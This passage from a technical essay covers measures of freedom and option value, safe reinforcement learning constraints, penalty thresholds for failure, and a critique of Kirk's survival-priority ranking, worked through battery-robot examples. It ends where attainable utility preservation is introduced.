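One might try to fix this by counting only the options that matter. Jones and Sugden call an option significant if some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. They wanted a significant option to increase freedom and an insignificant one to leave it unchanged, while sets with a single option still tied. Barberà and colleagues give the short proof that this is impossible if every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping:

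$$\{\text{walk, hop}\}\succ\{\text{hop}\}\sim\{\text{walk}\}\sim\{\text{walk, hop}\}.$$

The set on the left would offer more freedom than itself, which is impossible. So anyone who wants to reward significant options and ignore worthless ones has to accept that one option on its own can be better than another. The measure must then include some judgement about what is worth having.

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, include such judgements in a different way. To compare two sets, they pool the options from both, ask which still matter in the pool, and count how many of those each set contains. This is plain counting if every option always matters, and a comparison of the best options if only the best one ever matters. Between these extremes, the ranking can be circular. Suppose one option, $x$, makes three others pointless but not a further two. Then the three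 beat the two by 3 to 2, the two beat $x$ by 2 to 1, and $x$ beats the three by 1 to 0. Each set loses to another, so an agent choosing among them can't maximise this measure.

### Options for goals not yet known

There is a way of valuing options that doesn't involve counting them. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set now and pick one item from it later. They never prefer a smaller set to a larger one that contains it, and they may strictly prefer a combination of two sets to either set alone. Such people can be described as uncertain about their own future tastes. If taste $k$ has probability $p_k$ and gives item $x$ the value $u_k(x)$, the set $A$ is worth

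$$V(A)=\sum_k p_k\,\max_{x\in A}u_k(x).$$

Suppose a diner books a restaurant today and will order tomorrow, when she is equally likely to want fish or steak. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other one 2. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 6 to her on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. Adding an identical fish dish or an inedible dish to either menu doesn't change its value. A restaurant with a single dish worth 12 to her in either mood is better than the one that serves both fish and steak.

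Kreps's theorem does not determine which set of possible tastes lies behind a person's choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, use a richer set of choices and show that the set of possible tastes is then essentially unique. They also allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves because an extra option can harm them, such as a dieter who chooses a restaurant without desserts.

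The same idea works for an agent with uncertain goals. Its *attainable utility* for a goal is the best return it could still get from its present state if it pursued that goal. Averaging over goals gives

$$\bar V(s)=\sum_k p_k V_k^*(s),$$

where $V_k^*(s)$ is the attainable utility for goal $k$. A later section covers a penalty for AI systems built on attainable utility.

This measure distinguishes the battery robot from the trapped spaceship. Suppose the robot's possible goals are to visit distance 1, 2 or 3 and return safely. It can achieve each goal from anywhere in the kernel, since it can always go home and recharge first. Having only one viable action at distance 3 may delay the next visit but doesn't prevent it. The spaceship, by contrast, has permanently lost every goal that requires it to climb.

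Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine a close relative of this average, which Heitzig and Potham proposed. It uses the probability $C_k(s)$ that a person would reach goal $k$ if she pursued it:

$$\log_2\sum_k C_k(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta\ge 1.$$

With $\zeta=1$, two goals that each have a 50 per cent chance of success together count as much as one certain goal. A larger $\zeta$ gives more weight to reliable success. In the world with the seven switches, all four probabilities are 0 when the switches work and 1 in the useful setting, so the useful setting scores higher on this measure.

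The table shows how the measures handle three awkward cases.

| Measure | Two near-identical options | A worthless option | One excellent option and no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of viable actions | Count as two | Counts if it is viable | 1, the lowest score in the kernel |
| Policy entropy | Can count as two | Can count if it is viable | 0 for that step |
| Empowerment | Count as two if the sensor can tell their outcomes apart | Counts if the sensor registers its outcome | 0 bits |
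| Pattanaik and Xu's ranking | Count as two | Counts | Ties with one terrible option |
| Kreps's value of a set | The second adds little or nothing | Adds nothing | High if it suits the likely tastes |
| Average attainable utility | The second adds little or nothing | Adds nothing | High if it serves the likely goals |

The last two measures do best, but someone has to supply the list of tastes or goals. An option that looks worthless judged by that list may be vital for a goal that nobody included. Much of empowerment's appeal is that it needs no such list.

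The choice of measure matters even without contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was someone's possible goal, so no option was worthless. Empowerment ordered roughly one in five pairs of states within an environment differently from a score that rises with the chances of reaching the goals.

### What an agent gives up for more options

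Of the measures above, policy entropy has the most direct experimental evidence on what more options cost. Massiani and colleagues study agents that choose, among the safe policies, the one that maximises

$$G+\alpha S,$$

where $G$ is the expected return and $S$ the long-run entropy. The number $\alpha$, called the *temperature*, sets how much return the agent will give up for more randomness. For instance, compare a single action worth 5 with a choice among ten actions worth 3 each. The choice among ten is worth $3+\alpha\ln 10$ to the agent, so it prefers the ten mediocre actions once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.87.

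Raising the temperature can only move the best policy one way. Let $G_\alpha$ and $S_\alpha$ be the return and entropy of the best policy at temperature $\alpha$, and let $\beta$ be a higher temperature. Each policy is the best at its own temperature, so

$$G_\alpha+\alpha S_\alpha\ge G_\beta+\alpha S_\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad G_\beta+\beta S_\beta\ge G_\alpha+\beta S_\alpha.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta-\alpha)(S_\beta-S_\alpha)\ge 0$, so entropy never falls as the temperature rises. The first inequality then gives $G_\alpha-G_\beta\ge\alpha(S_\beta-S_\alpha)\ge 0$, so the return never rises. At very high temperatures, the policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone.

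All this assumes the agent knows which actions are viable. A learner usually doesn't, and has to rely on a penalty for failure. A large enough finite penalty makes the best policy safe if there is no entropy bonus. But with the bonus, the best policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty can still push the probability of each fatal action below any chosen limit, and bring the policy as close as desired to the best safe one. If the limit is low enough, an agent that always takes the policy's most likely action is completely safe.

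The penalty must increase with the temperature, because the entropy bonus eventually outweighs any fixed penalty. It may also have to be very large if failure comes long after the fatal choice, because the discount factor shrinks the penalty at every step in between.

In the grid world with the cliff, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the far side. At moderate temperatures it takes the detour described earlier. When it maximises entropy alone, its most likely path from the left leads to the top left corner, away from both the cliff and the target. It would have its full choice of actions forever at the target, but to get there it must first pass through cells where it has fewer actions available.

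The other two experiments used standard simulated robots. One was a pendulum that started upright and failed once it tilted 90 degrees. Its reward was highest at a 40-degree lean, but its motor was too weak to hold it there, so the best return lay close to the edge of the viability kernel. The other was a one-legged hopper rewarded for moving forward and staying upright. The researchers trained each robot 25 times at each of ten temperatures, without disturbances. They then had it take its most likely action at every step, added random noise to those actions, and recorded how often it avoided failure. In the table, half-strength noise can change an action by up to half of the maximum control input.

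| Temperature | Pendulum, half-strength noise | Pendulum, full-strength noise | Hopper, half-strength noise | Hopper, full-strength noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 83% | 48% |

Higher temperatures made both robots much harder to knock over, though the benefit levelled off and the hopper's results varied widely between training runs. Higher temperatures also reduced both robots' reward when there was no noise. The pendulum stood more upright, away from the angle that gave the highest reward, and the hopper moved more slowly. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned to stand still and collect only the reward for staying upright.

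The researchers found the link between entropy and robustness experimentally and leave a precise theory to future work. They also compared only different temperatures. A robot that kept a fixed distance from danger might have done as well, so the experiments don't establish that the robot did better because it had more options.

They do show that staying viable and maximising options are different aims. At temperature zero, the agent still takes only viable actions and gets the best return any safe policy can achieve. Any return it loses at higher temperatures is given up for extra options, in addition to any return lost to safety. If the agent knows its goal, its surroundings are predictable and its actions never go wrong, the extra options don't benefit it. The pendulum and the hopper did benefit, because noise sometimes replaced their chosen action with a worse one, and a robot with more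 viable actions is more likely to survive that.

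## When staying safe costs nothing

An agent that seeks extra options may earn less for it, but an agent that only has to stay viable can sometimes earn as much as one that is under no rule at all. To find out when, it helps to start with an agent that knows its surroundings, has one fixed goal and always finds the best policy. (The next section covers agents whose goal may be wrong.)

As the inequality for the desert road showed, a safety rule can't raise the best attainable return. It leaves that return unchanged exactly when some best policy is safe. If a best policy is safe, the agent can still use it under the rule. Conversely, if the best safe policy earns as much as any policy can, it is a best policy itself. (The proof assumes that best policies exist, which they do with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1.)

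A safety rule doesn't lower the best performance an agent can achieve if at least one of its best policies is safe. Another best policy may be fatal, and an agent that is indifferent between the two might choose the fatal one without the rule.

### The price of a little risk

The *shadow price* of a safety constraint is the rate at which the best attainable return rises as the agent's maximum allowed probability of failure, $\eta$, increases from zero. In the usual mathematics of constrained decisions, it is the multiplier on the constraint. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a positive multiplier means that the best policy goes right up to the limit, and a multiplier of zero means that the best policy meets the constraint anyway.

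If the graph of an agent's best return against permitted risk is flat at zero risk, it is flat everywhere, so the agent gains nothing from being allowed to fail, however much risk the designer permits. This is because the graph never gets steeper as the permitted risk increases. An agent can toss a coin at the outset to decide between two policies, so its best return at a permitted risk of 50 per cent is at least halfway between its best returns at 0 and 100 per cent, and the same reasoning applies along the rest of the graph.

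The battery robot needs some rewards before it can face a conflict. Suppose it earns 2 on reaching distance 3 and 10 on reaching distance 4, and both rewards become available again at every recharge. A reward that arrives at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. With its battery of six units, the robot can travel to distance 3 and back for ever. Each trip takes six steps, and together the trips are worth

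$$S=2\gamma^3+2\gamma^9+2\gamma^{15}+\dots=\frac{2\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^6}.$$

The robot can also go on to distance 4, collect both rewards once and run out of power two steps later. That one-way trip is worth

$$O=2\gamma^3+10\gamma^4.$$

The robot could make $k$ safe trips first and the one-way trip afterwards. This gives $(1-\gamma^{6k})S+\gamma^{6k}O$, a weighted average of $S$ and $O$, so it never exceeds the larger of the two. If the one-way trip is worth more and the robot is allowed to fail with probability $\eta$, its best policy is to choose that trip at the start with probability $\eta$. The shadow price is therefore $O-S$ when this is positive, and zero otherwise.

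| Discount factor | Safe trips for ever | One-way trip | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 3.11 | 8.02 | 4.91 |
| 0.95 | 6.47 | 9.86 | 3.39 |
| 0.97 | 10.93 | 10.68 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 33.16 | 11.55 | 0 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, allowing the robot to fail once in a hundred times would raise its best return by about 0.05. The safe trips are worth at least as much as the one-way trip when $5\gamma^6+\gamma^5\ge 5$, which holds for discount factors of about 0.969 or more. In that range, the rule does not reduce a perfect optimiser's return.

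### What has to be true for the price to be zero

The price is zero in the last two rows because a stranded robot earns nothing more, because the robot cares enough about later trips, and because the 10 points at distance 4 are not too many compared with those trips. A simple comparison combines these three conditions. Suppose a fatal action leads to failure within $H$ steps, failure ends all reward, and no step pays more than $r_{\max}$. Suppose also that an agent that stays safe can always earn at least $r_{\min}$ per step. The fatal action then yields at most $r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ and the safe one at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, so the safe action is better whenever

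$$r_{\max}\,(1-\gamma^H)<r_{\min}.$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) adds a penalty for every step after failure to this comparison and calculates how large the penalty must be. With no penalty, a fatal action that gives ten times the safe reward for four steps is worse than staying safe when the discount factor is above 0.974. If the agent can collect that reward for 40 steps, the discount factor must exceed 0.997. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The battery robot never meets it because it receives no reward on five steps out of six, yet its best policy is safe at discount factors above 0.969.

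An agent may seek failure if failure ends a stream of losses. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises expected reward. It proves that if death counts as a reward of zero for ever, the agent avoids certain death when its other rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. Adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what such an agent does, but here it does, because the value of death stays fixed at zero while the other rewards change.

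The battery robot behaves the same way if each step it runs reduces its reward by 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the safe trips are worth −65.8 and the one-way trip is worth 5.8. Raising the discount factor makes this worse because the robot gives more weight to future losses.

**The agent values future rewards enough.** Patience favors safety when staying safe is rewarding. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every decision process with finitely many states and actions has a threshold discount factor. A policy that is optimal at any discount factor above the threshold remains optimal as the agent becomes more patient. In a deterministic system, a doomed agent can collect only a limited total reward, while an agent following a safe routine with positive average reward accumulates reward without limit. So if the agent can reach such a routine,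 every optimal policy above the threshold is safe.

The threshold can be very close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a general bound for deterministic systems with $n$ states and whole-number rewards no larger than $W$. If $1/(1-\gamma)>8Wn^3$, a policy that is best for the discount factor $\gamma$ also has the best long-run average reward. For the battery robot, this guarantee requires a discount factor above 0.9999997, even if we count only the 37 non-failed states. The actual threshold is 0.969, so the bound is very cautious here. For systems with randomness, the paper reports cases in which $1/(1-\gamma)$ at the threshold grows roughly as $2^{n/3}$, so adding 30 states can multiply it by about a thousand.

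In a deterministic system like this one, a patient enough agent will always give up a one-off prize to stay safe. If the reward at distance 4 were 100 instead of 10, the robot would need a discount factor of about 0.997 to prefer the safe trips. But even a very patient agent may take a risk for a prize that lasts. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in safety, and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of failure would raise this to 2 per step for ever. The gamble is worth an average of 1.8 per step, so the agent takes it at any discount factor close to 1.

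Giving the robot an eight-unit battery can also remove the conflict, because it then has just enough power to reach distance 4 and return to the dock. If a policy ends in failure, its last trip earns at most the same 2 and 10 points. A safe robot can collect these points just as early and then continue working. The rule against running out of power therefore doesn't reduce the best total discounted reward the robot can earn, whatever the discount factor.

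**The failure set is right.** Suppose a cautious designer also counts being away from the dock with one unit of charge as failure. The robot with six units passes through that state on the last step home from distance 3, so it may now go no farther than distance 2, where there is no reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, the rule, which previously took away no reward, now takes away the whole 33.16. A designer can also leave a failure out of the set. If the way to distance 3 crosses a fire exit where the robot sometimes knocks people over, a rule that covers only running out of power still has a shadow price of zero, but it doesn't protect those people.

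### A rule that is free and a rule that helps

A perfect optimiser gains nothing from a free constraint, since it would have stayed safe anyway, but agents that plan less well may gain a lot. Suppose the robot with six units plans only four steps ahead. At every step, it chooses the plan with the highest total reward over the next four steps and takes rewards as early as it can. Starting from the dock, it goes to distance 4 to collect the 12 points within reach, then is stranded there and earns nothing more.

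If the same planner may take only viable actions, the best plan it can find from the dock is to go to distance 3 for 2 points. It must then return home. It matches the one-way trip's 12 points on its sixth visit to distance 3, at step 33, and passes that total on its seventh, at step 39. At a discount factor of 0.99, the rule raises the planner's return from 11.55 to 33.16. At 0.9, the one-way trip is the better choice, and the rule lowers the return from 8.02 to 3.11. The planner acts the same way in both cases, so the benefit of the rule depends on how much the designer values the later trips.

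With eight units, following the rule loses no reward at any discount factor, but the four-step planner still needs it. When this robot reaches distance 4, it is four steps from the dock and at least seven from any further reward, so all its plans look equally good. It may stay where it is until it can no longer get back to the dock.

Looking further ahead can make the rule unnecessary. With six units and a horizon of seven steps, the robot at distance 3 can either go on to distance 4 for 10 points or return to the dock and then make a one-way trip for 12, so it returns. The comparison is the same each time it reaches distance 3, so it always plans to strand itself on the next trip but never makes that one-way trip. In Yang and colleagues' braking simulation, the controller also stopped driving into unavoidable collisions once its constraints covered enough future steps. But a designer often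 can't know how many steps are enough, whereas the kernel covers all of them.

### Safe value functions: safety through a penalty

Designers often penalize failure instead of forbidding it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such penalties rarely guarantee safety. An agent with a penalty of 100 for a collision may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the designer has misjudged how large the penalty needs to be. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues asked when a penalty gives the same result as a ban.

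They compared two problems. In the constrained problem, the agent looks for the highest return among safe policies. In the penalised problem, it may use any policy but loses $p$ points on entering the failure set. They proved that whenever the penalty exceeds a finite threshold $p^*$, every solution of the penalised problem is safe and also solves the constrained one. They call the resulting value function, which gives the best attainable return from each state, a *safe value function*.

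The proof relies on the fact that safe policies never incur the penalty, so their returns don't change as $p$ grows. Outside the viability kernel, every policy incurs it. If failure comes within $T$ steps, the penalty lowers the return there by at least $p\,\gamma^T$. Once $p$ is large enough, leaving the kernel is always worse than staying, and increasing $p$ further only widens the gap. A penalty above the threshold therefore never makes a perfect optimiser too cautious.

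For discrete steps, their threshold is

$$p^*=\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward outside the kernel, $R_{\text{leave}}$ the highest reward for a nonviable action, $R_{\text{stay}}$ the lowest reward for a viable action, and $V_{\min}$ the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel.

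For the battery robot at its dock, the threshold can be calculated exactly. The one-way trip ends in failure at step 6, so the safe trips are better once $p\,\gamma^6$ exceeds $O-S$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty must exceed about 9.2, which is the shadow price of 4.91 divided by $0.9^6$ because the penalty comes six steps later. The general formula gives about 95 because it has to cover every starting state and assumes that a doomed robot earns the top reward of 10 at every step until it stops.

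For an impatient agent, the necessary penalty can be far larger than the prize. At a discount factor of 0.3, deterring the robot at its dock from pursuing a prize of 10 takes a penalty of about 111. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. If the penalty applies when the robot reaches distance 4 with two units left, instead of when it stops, a penalty of 10 is enough.

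More patience doesn't always lower the threshold. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls off the near edge. Rewards fade by a factor of $e$ over a time $\tau$. If the shelf takes five units of time to cross and the fall takes one, the threshold penalty is about 59 when $\tau$ is 0.2 and 4.3 when $\tau$ is 2. It then rises towards 6 as $\tau$ grows further, because a more patient robot gives more weight to the points it loses crossing the shelf.

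How the designer writes the reward also matters. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to reach a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for being at rest in that orbit, any penalty for failure above zero was enough. Engineers often add intermediate rewards to make learning easier, but a reward for being near the right height at any speed raised the necessary penalty to 111, because the satellite could now earn reward on its way to failure. Subtracting reward for high speed and thruster use raised it to 136. In these cases the conflict between safety and reward came from the designer's approximation of the task, since the task itself could be completed from anywhere in the kernel.

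The theorem covers only deterministic systems and a ban on all risk. A designer who wants to permit a little risk can't do it reliably with a penalty. In one example, the best policy within a risk limit of 1 per cent takes the fatal action with a probability of 0.1. But the agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10, never takes it if the penalty is above 10, and is indifferent at exactly 10. It is also an open question whether the theorem holds for neural networks, which only approximate the value function. A very large penalty can also make learning harder.

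Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty for systems with chance, where the agent may be unable to avoid all risk. Their agents work without a discount factor until they reach an end state, which may be safe or unsafe. If rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, a reward for unsafe end states below both $R_{\min}$ and

$$(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

makes the best policy as safe as possible. $D$ is the longest expected time that any policy takes to reach an end state. $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending, and is 1 in a deterministic system. The less control the agent has, the larger the penalty must be. They also state that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but this can't be true in general. An agent that pays 1 per step, with its goal one step away and the danger two steps away, needs no extra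 penalty at all.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues' main experiment shows that ending an agent's reward at failure may not make it careful. A simulated robot earned reward for moving towards goals among hazards, and any collision ended the run with a reward of −1. Agents trained with three standard methods still crashed often, even though two of the methods were supposed to keep collisions at zero. These agents had learned short, risky routes that collected reward quickly. A fourth agent, which estimated its own penalty from the returns it had seen, crashed far less but also earned less. The researchers attribute its lower return to the reward for approaching the goal. None of the four agents was a perfect optimiser, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost reward was unavoidable.

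In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) do not use a separate penalty. Their agent learns both its expected return and a safety value for its own policy. The smaller of the two limits an action's value, so extra reward stops counting once the expected return exceeds the safety value. They prove that, for finite systems, learning converges to policies that maximise the task's return while staying safe. In tests with neural networks, their agents came close to zero violations. The designer still has to decide how much return a given safety margin is worth, because the two must be on the same scale.

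### Can survival come strictly first?

In *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, Kirk (2026) argues that no finite penalty for failure is legitimate when the failure is permanent. He concludes that survival must have strict priority, with performance used only to break exact ties.

For a strategy $\sigma$ that fails at time $T$, he lists the chances of surviving past each step:

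$$C(\sigma)=\big(P(T>1),\,P(T>2),\,P(T>3),\dots\big).$$

He compares two strategies by the first number on which their lists differ. If the lists are identical, the strategy with the higher expected payoff among surviving runs wins. He says that this priority is not a preference he has assumed, but follows from three requirements on any sensible ranking:

- The ranking must not change if somebody assigns different payoffs to histories that end in failure.
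- Two strategies that can both survive, and that lead to the same things when they do, must rank equally.
- Among strategies with identical survival lists, the ranking must follow the expected payoff given survival.

Most of the argument depends on the first requirement. A game with permanent failure has no moves after the failure, so in Kirk's view any number assigned to that failure comes from outside the game. The battery robot illustrates his objection. At a discount factor of 0.9, the one-way trip is better if failure has no extra penalty, and the safe trips are better if the penalty is 10. Under his rule, the safe trips are better at every discount factor, and nobody has to choose a penalty.

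However, the second requirement in the derivation, as Kirk states it, contradicts his own ranking. Two strategies might lead to the same things if they survive, but one might have a 99 per cent chance of survival and the other 50 per cent. The requirement makes them equal, but his ranking places the first higher. His proof suggests that he meant the requirement to apply only to strategies with the same chance of survival.

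With that repair the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose all payoffs are positive, and rank strategies by

$$P(\text{survival})\times\text{expected payoff given survival}.$$

This rule meets all three requirements because it ignores whatever payoffs anyone assigns to failed runs and follows the expected payoff among strategies with identical survival lists. Yet it accepts a lower chance of survival for a high enough payoff: it ranks a 90 per cent chance of 12 points above a certain 10, but not a 90 per cent chance of 11. In effect, it gives every failed run a value of zero. An agent can therefore act as if failure had a value even when its design assigns none, as Martin and colleagues noticed in their idealised agents, which behave as if death had a reward of zero.

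Another problem with Kirk's step-by-step comparison is that it can favor a strategy that is certain to fail, even though it is meant to put survival first. Suppose one strategy has a one-in-a-billion risk of failure at step 1 and is safe from then on, while another is perfectly safe at step 1 and certain to fail at step 2. The comparison ranks the second strategy higher because it is safer at step 1. This contradicts Kirk's claim that his ranking is the limit of ordinary rankings with ever larger penalties for failure, because the penalty he uses is a weighted sum over all steps, which favors the nearly safe strategy. Kirk allows other measures of survival, and using the overall chance of never failing would avoid this problem.

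The tie-break has a weakness too, because it counts only surviving runs. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) points out that a planner whose score leaves out failed runs can improve that score by letting its worst-scoring runs fail. Likewise, if two strategies fail equally often and at the same times, Kirk's rule favours the one whose failures fall on the runs that would have scored lowest.

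Later in the paper, Kirk adds more conditions, such as that the ranking should not depend on the units of payoff. Another is that even the smallest survival advantage must eventually outweigh any difference in performance, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. He acknowledges that someone who drops one of these conditions can still rank strategies coherently.

The remaining premise is that a ranking must not depend on how anyone values failure. But people do treat ruin as a finite loss. They accept a small risk of death for a quicker journey or a better-paid job, and firms borrow money although debt can bankrupt them. In Kirk's own example, a bank run, a depositor who is too late receives a liquidation payoff that is at least zero but less than the full deposit. The depositors in his model take this payoff into account when they decide whether to withdraw. Kirk is right that the rules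 of a game don't determine what failure is worth, but it doesn't follow that a sensible ranking must ignore what it is worth to the people concerned.

Some engineers would side with him in practice. *SB-TRPO* (2025) objects that most work on safe reinforcement learning tolerates a certain amount of cost, and holds that in truly safety-critical uses no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. That is a reasonable demand where a policy with no risk exists. In such cases, though, a finite price often leads to the same choices. In an earlier paper, Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, himself used a finite penalty to keep a dominant state from squeezing a dependent one until it collapses. He assumed that a safe action is always available and that every unsafe one carries at least some minimum probability $q$ of collapse. If payoffs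 lie between $-u$ and $u$ per period, an unsafe action can gain at most $2u/(1-\gamma)$ over the whole future, so a penalty above

$$\frac{2u}{(1-\gamma)\,q}$$

is enough to deter it.

This penalty grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Strict priority and a finite penalty therefore differ mainly when risks are very small or when every useful action is risky. For example, every useful trip is risky for the battery robot whose wheels slip on one step in a hundred. With six units of charge, a visit to distance 3 earns 2 points, but a slip on any of the three steps home strands the robot. This happens on about 3 per cent of visits. At a discount factor of 0.99, the visits are worth making if the penalty for losing the robot is less than about 69 points. Under Kirk's rule, the robot stays at its dock for ever, even if that penalty is only 5 points.

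## Keeping options open when the goal may be wrong

The battery robot compares its safe trips with the one-way trip using the rewards its designer wrote down. If those rewards are wrong, the comparison is wrong too, and an irreversible action may destroy something the designer later turns out to want. Keeping options open is therefore useful even in a perfectly predictable world. Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop land whose value as wilderness nobody yet knew.

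### What it is worth to wait and learn

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry showed that comparing average costs and benefits undervalues preservation if development is permanent and better information will come later.

Suppose an owner can use up a resource now for a gain of 6. If she keeps it, it is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or 0, and she can still use it up later for 5. If she has to decide whether to use it up later before she learns its value, keeping it is worth 5 on average, so she should use it now. If she learns the value first, she can keep the resource when it is worth 10 and use it up for 5 when it is worth 0. Keeping it for now is then worth 7.5 on average, which is better than 6.

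The *option value* is the 2.5 that learning adds. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact definition, under the name quasi-option value:

$$\text{QOV}=V_{\text{learning}}(\text{keep})-V_{\text{no learning}}(\text{keep}).$$

A positive option value doesn't mean that keeping wins. If late use gives only 1, learning still helps, but not enough.

| Value of late use | Use it now | Keep it, without learning | Keep it, with learning | Option value |
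|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

In a simple cost–benefit analysis that compares using the resource now with keeping it forever, immediate use is better by 1. Traeger proves that immediate use is right only if this advantage exceeds the option value plus the value of being able to use the resource later without learning, which is zero here. The advantage of 1 fails this test in the first case, where the option value is 2.5, and passes it in the second, where the option value is 0.5. He also warns that writers on investment use "option value" for a different quantity, the net gain from being able to postpone the decision, which is 1.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

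The information also has to be accurate enough. Suppose a test tells the owner whether the resource is valuable and is right with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least one half. If late use is worth 5, keeping the resource is worth $2.5+5q$, so keeping it is the better choice only if the test is right more than 70 per cent of the time. The information must also arrive even if she leaves the resource alone. Hanemann (1985) says in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it comes with time, whatever the owner does. But a miner who can find out what a deposit contains only by digging learns nothing by waiting.

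### When learning favours the irreversible choice

When the choice is all or nothing, the prospect of better information never weakens the case for the reversible option. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a short proof. Suppose an owner must either use up a resource now or keep all of it. If she uses it up, later information can't change what she does, so immediate use is worth the same however much she will learn. Keeping it is worth at least as much with more information as with less.

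However, many decisions are matters of degree, and Epstein showed that for these, the prospect of learning more can lead people to keep either more or less flexibility. In one of his models, a person divides her wealth between spending in three periods. Her savings earn a known return at first and an uncertain one later. Saving is the flexible choice because she can't recover money she has spent. Yet if she knows she will learn the later return before choosing how much to spend in the second period, she may save either more or less in the first.

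Whether she does depends on how strongly she dislikes uneven spending, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. Suppose she has 100 to spend, earns no interest in the first period, and can later make an investment that is equally likely to quadruple her money or cut it to a quarter. With a risk aversion of 0.5, the prospect of learning the return raises her first-period saving from 71.9 to 73.8. With a risk aversion of 2, it lowers her saving from 71.1 to 70.3. Learning gives her a reason to save because it makes money more useful later, but also a reason to spend now because it makes her future more comfortable. The reason to spend is stronger when risk aversion is above 1.

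Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that learning favours flexibility more widely than this suggests. They show that some conditions other economists had treated as necessary for the effect are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They also consider the remaining exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Yet in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they still find that the effect fails for people who are unwilling to shift spending between periods, like the more risk-averse saver.

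A more practical objection is that waiting can be irreversible too. In the second row of the table, the owner who waits permanently gives up a chance to earn 6. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes the same problem for pollution. Emissions may do permanent damage, which favours acting early, but a power company can't recover the money it spends on cleaner equipment, which favours waiting to see whether it is needed.

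Pindyck calculates how long to wait in a model where the harm per unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. If there is no upward or downward trend, volatility is 20 per cent and the discount rate is 4 per cent a year, the harm must reach twice the level at which an ordinary cost–benefit analysis would recommend cutting emissions before doing so is worthwhile. Here, the value of keeping options open counts against the protective rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the general point in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that irreversible harms can lie on all sides of a problem and that regulation can itself cause them.

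### When the reward leaves something out

Suppose the owner hands the decision to an agent and rewards it only for what the resource earns when used up. The reward is 6 for using it immediately and 5 for using it later. It leaves out the possibility that the resource is worth 10 if kept, so the agent uses it up immediately.

Now the owner adds a rule that the agent must wait until she has learned the value. Half the time she tells it to keep the resource, for which it gets no reward, and half the time it earns 5. Its average stated reward falls by 3.5, from 6 to 2.5, but the average value of the result to the owner rises from 6 to 7.5. The inequality from the desert road still holds for each reward taken separately, but a rule that lowers the stated reward can still give the owner more of what she wants.

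This rule works because the owner knew what she might have left out. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a method for designers who lack that knowledge. It treats reward design as a repeated process in which the designers write a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct any mistakes they see. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine. But the machine was useful for many purposes, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

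Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, subtracts a penalty from the stated reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

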